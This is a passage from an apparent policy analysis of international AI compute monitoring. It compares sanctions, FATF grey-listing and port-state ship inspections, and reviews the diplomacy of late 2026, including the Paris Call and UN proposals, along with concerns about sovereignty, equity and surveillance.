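Russia shelters bulletproof hosts and already faces most of these pressures. The United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the EU cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments. Governments can't threaten Russia with penalties they have already imposed. They could offer to lift some, but the sanctions are tied to the war, and few governments would trade them for access to data centres.

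Cutting internet connections has had little visible effect so far. In March 2022 two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, cut off Russian customers, but Russia stayed online through other carriers and its bulletproof hosts kept working. A complete disconnection would do more damage than this to hosts with foreign customers, but it would also cut ordinary Russians off from independent news. A cluster training a private model could still keep running without a foreign connection once it had its data.

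Secondary sanctions have worked better, because they target companies with more to lose than Russia. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and in March 2024 China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier. But trade between the two countries reached a record high in 2024 as a whole, so traders evidently found other routes.

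Such sanctions on compute would target whoever sold, shipped or financed AI chips for Russia. They might keep a cluster of 3,200 chips out of the country or make it much more expensive. They would do little to stop a single eight-chip server, which a smuggler could bring in with one shipment, and they would not get foreign inspectors into a Russian data centre. Russian police have arrested people at Aeza and Media Land, but over crimes that mattered to Russia, so requests from abroad seem likely to succeed only when they serve a Russian interest.

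### The argument from "offshore" finance

In *Offshore*, a Lawfare article, Nussbaum (2023) predicts that AI companies will avoid regulation the way wealthy people avoid tax. In the article's example, a firm wants to produce election misinformation that its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda runs a model licensed from Ireland in a rented Brazilian data centre, using data from a country with weak privacy law, and sends the profits to Guernsey. An investigator would need help from all of these places.

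Nussbaum adds that shipowners register vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules. Ships are huge and easy to track, so if their owners can escape regulation, software owners should find it even easier.

This argument is persuasive for running finished models, which was Nussbaum's main concern. In 2023 the best systems belonged to large companies with reputations to protect, and Nussbaum expected them to spread to smaller and less careful organisations. Open-weight models have since spread to such organisations. The argument is weaker for training a large model, because the developer needs thousands of chips from a few manufacturers and several megawatts of power. The developer also cannot move a 3,200-chip cluster to another country in seconds, as a banker can move money.

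Nussbaum expects the response to resemble the fight against money laundering, with technology companies enlisted to check their customers, joint investigations, and help from journalists and whistleblowers. Nussbaum admits that this may not work very well.

### Blacklisting countries for weak controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and reviews how well countries apply them. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public grey list while they fix them. It puts the worst cases on a blacklist and can ask all countries to take measures against them. The FATF cannot fine anyone, and its power comes mainly from banks, which treat customers in listed countries as riskier and check them more closely or drop them.

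Estimates of the cost vary. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the grey list. For a country with a $30 billion economy, that is about $2.3 billion, or 38 times what country C gained by staying outside. Using payment data from SWIFT, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer cross-border payments, but the number they sent did not change.

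Neither figure reliably predicts the effect on a particular country. Countries are often listed when they have other problems that frighten investors. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and attracted record foreign investment in both 2022 and 2023. It still reformed its controls to get off the list, perhaps because its leaders cared about the country's reputation as a financial centre.

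Listing has changed laws more than practice. In a 2022 review of 120 countries, the FATF found that 52% had the necessary laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were using them effectively. This would be a serious weakness for compute oversight, where shell companies are often used to hide identities. A country could get off the AI grey list by passing an exemplary law on customer checks, without ever auditing a data centre.

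The analogy with the FATF's blacklist holds best for countries that want to become AI hubs. Chip sellers, cloud companies and lenders could all treat a listed country as risky, much as banks do, which would affect every new project there. The analogy fails for a country that already has the chips it needs, because a finished data centre doesn't depend on daily foreign payments as a bank does. It also fails for states that accept isolation, such as Iran and North Korea, which have spent years on the blacklist. Politics can also keep a large country off the list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but over the next two years it turned down Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

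### Inspecting ships in port

Port inspections let countries enforce safety rules on ships registered in permissive countries, without those countries' cooperation. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship wherever it is registered. The group also ranks flag countries on white, grey and black lists according to how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships from badly ranked countries face more inspections, and the group can ban repeat offenders.

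The results are fairly good. The share of inspections that ended in detention fell from about 11% in 1995 to between 3% and 4% in the mid-2010s. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied more than 4,000 Swedish inspections and found 63% fewer reported deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, since a ship with an unusually bad result will often do better the next time. Some flags of convenience have found that a good record attracts business, and Liberia has long been on the white list.

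The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's power to evaluate a model before deciding whether Europeans may use it, wherever the developer trained it. Chip manufacturers could similarly refuse repairs and software updates for machines that fail a location check.

But a ship has to enter ports repeatedly to earn money, while a cluster can finish a training run without ever passing a checkpoint. Inspectors can also see rust or a missing lifeboat, but they can't tell how much compute went into a finished model by looking at it. Ships can also avoid strict ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers, many with obscure flags or false registrations, have carried Russian oil to buyers willing to receive them. An AI developer with a friendly government as its only customer would be in a similar position.

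### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments are now discussing AI safety at a high level but have said little about monitoring compute. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). That month, more than 20 leaders called for mandatory safety tests and a possible UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

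At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted systems for evaluation and verification. Countries would give up less by joining a narrow agreement, which in the payoff example is as useful as raising the penalty.

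Macron then hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The number of signatories depends on the date:

| Date | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 6 | 10 |
| 10 November | 9 | 9 |
| 23 November, by Macron's count | 18 | 11 |

The first row comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which was still open to new endorsements. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

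The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Together the two countries hold most of the world's AI compute, and Google owns more of it than any other company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the Call includes some of the largest users of compute.

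The Call's signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, outside testing "where appropriate", and faster warnings about serious incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak. The Call sets no shared limits on risk and does not mention chips or data centres. Two of its promises could still help with hidden compute, though they bind only the signatories. Developers agree to have a way of shutting down models during training and internal use, stages that the EU AI Act mostly leaves out. Governments agree to give whistleblowers confidential channels, and informants are one of the few ways to find a medium-sized secret cluster.

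At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to finish it within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for the framework. The next UN dialogue on AI governance is due in New York in 2027.

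The American government has shown little enthusiasm for this approach. In February, its delegation to a summit in New Delhi warned against centralised control of AI, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together several technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. However, Washington's chip rules show that it is willing to control compute on its own terms.

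### Sovereignty and the power of chip producers

A government may object that foreigners have no right to inspect its buildings or tell its companies whom to serve. Defenders of monitoring can answer that joining is voluntary and that other countries are free to decide who gets their chips. Port inspections work this way, since Panama can register any ship it likes, and France can refuse to let that ship leave a French port until its owner repairs it. This reply justifies withholding a benefit better than it justifies secondary sanctions, which punish a company for trade that its own country's law allows. Joining is also not very voluntary if refusing would cost a country several per cent of its GDP.

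A related worry is that the countries that make chips will write rules to suit themselves. American companies can already expand in Malaysia without the licences that local competitors need, and under the draft treaty described earlier, the United States and China would initially control the council. Publishing the criteria for penalties and letting an independent body hear appeals would help. The FATF has grey-listed its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, which is somewhat encouraging. However, it has never grey-listed a G7 country, so its record will not reassure those who suspect that the strongest members are exempt.

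### Unequal access to compute

Most countries have little compute and would be accepting limits on something they have never had. UN India (2026) reports that Guterres said in February that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". United Nations University warns of a two-tier system in which one group controls the technology and the other follows its rules.

Supporters can reply that a high threshold would affect hardly anyone in a country with few chips, and that the system could give such countries more compute than they have now. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies. A pool of 1,000 H100s would be useful to universities and hospitals across a region. It could also reach the EU's training threshold in about 290 days, so it would need monitoring too. That may be an advantage, because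 countries would get their compute from a building that inspectors were already in. However, the offer has to be reliable, because a country that gave up $60 million a year to join would have made a bad deal if the pool lost its funding after two years.

### Surveillance

Customer checks and chip registries would collect information that governments could misuse. An authoritarian government might use this information to find out which newspaper or opposition group was renting servers, and a democratic one might be tempted to pass a foreign company's plans to that company's competitors.

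The best protection is to collect little data. A monitoring body that only wants to find large training runs needs to know who controls a cluster, where it is and roughly how much work it has done, but it doesn't need to read anyone's prompts. A newspaper renting one server would never appear in the records if the threshold were several hundred chips, though many university laboratories would if it were 16. Lowering the threshold makes it harder to hide a training run by splitting it up, but it also puts more innocent people under observation. Better technology can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

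### A push towards rival suppliers

Pressure can also drive countries to suppliers that impose fewer checks. Officials worried in 2024 that refusing chips to Gulf states would push them closer to China. In the payoff example, the penalty costs C $150 million only if C cannot buy chips elsewhere. If Huawei could replace enough of the missing chips to cut that loss to $60 million, a 50% chance of the penalty would cost C only $30 million on average, and C would stay outside.

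American allies also want to depend less on the United States. In early December, the French presidency promoted a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European AI research, alongside the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). The call is separate from the November declaration on safety.

Huawei still makes only a small share of AI chips and has a large home market to supply, so few countries could replace Nvidia with it soon. That gives the countries that control the supply some time. They can keep buyers by making their conditions easier to accept than switching suppliers, with quick licences, predictable rules and inspections that do not leak secrets. This will not work on China, which is already building its own supply chain for reasons that go well beyond monitoring. If China's factories eventually export large numbers of AI chips, other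 countries will need China's agreement to track those chips.
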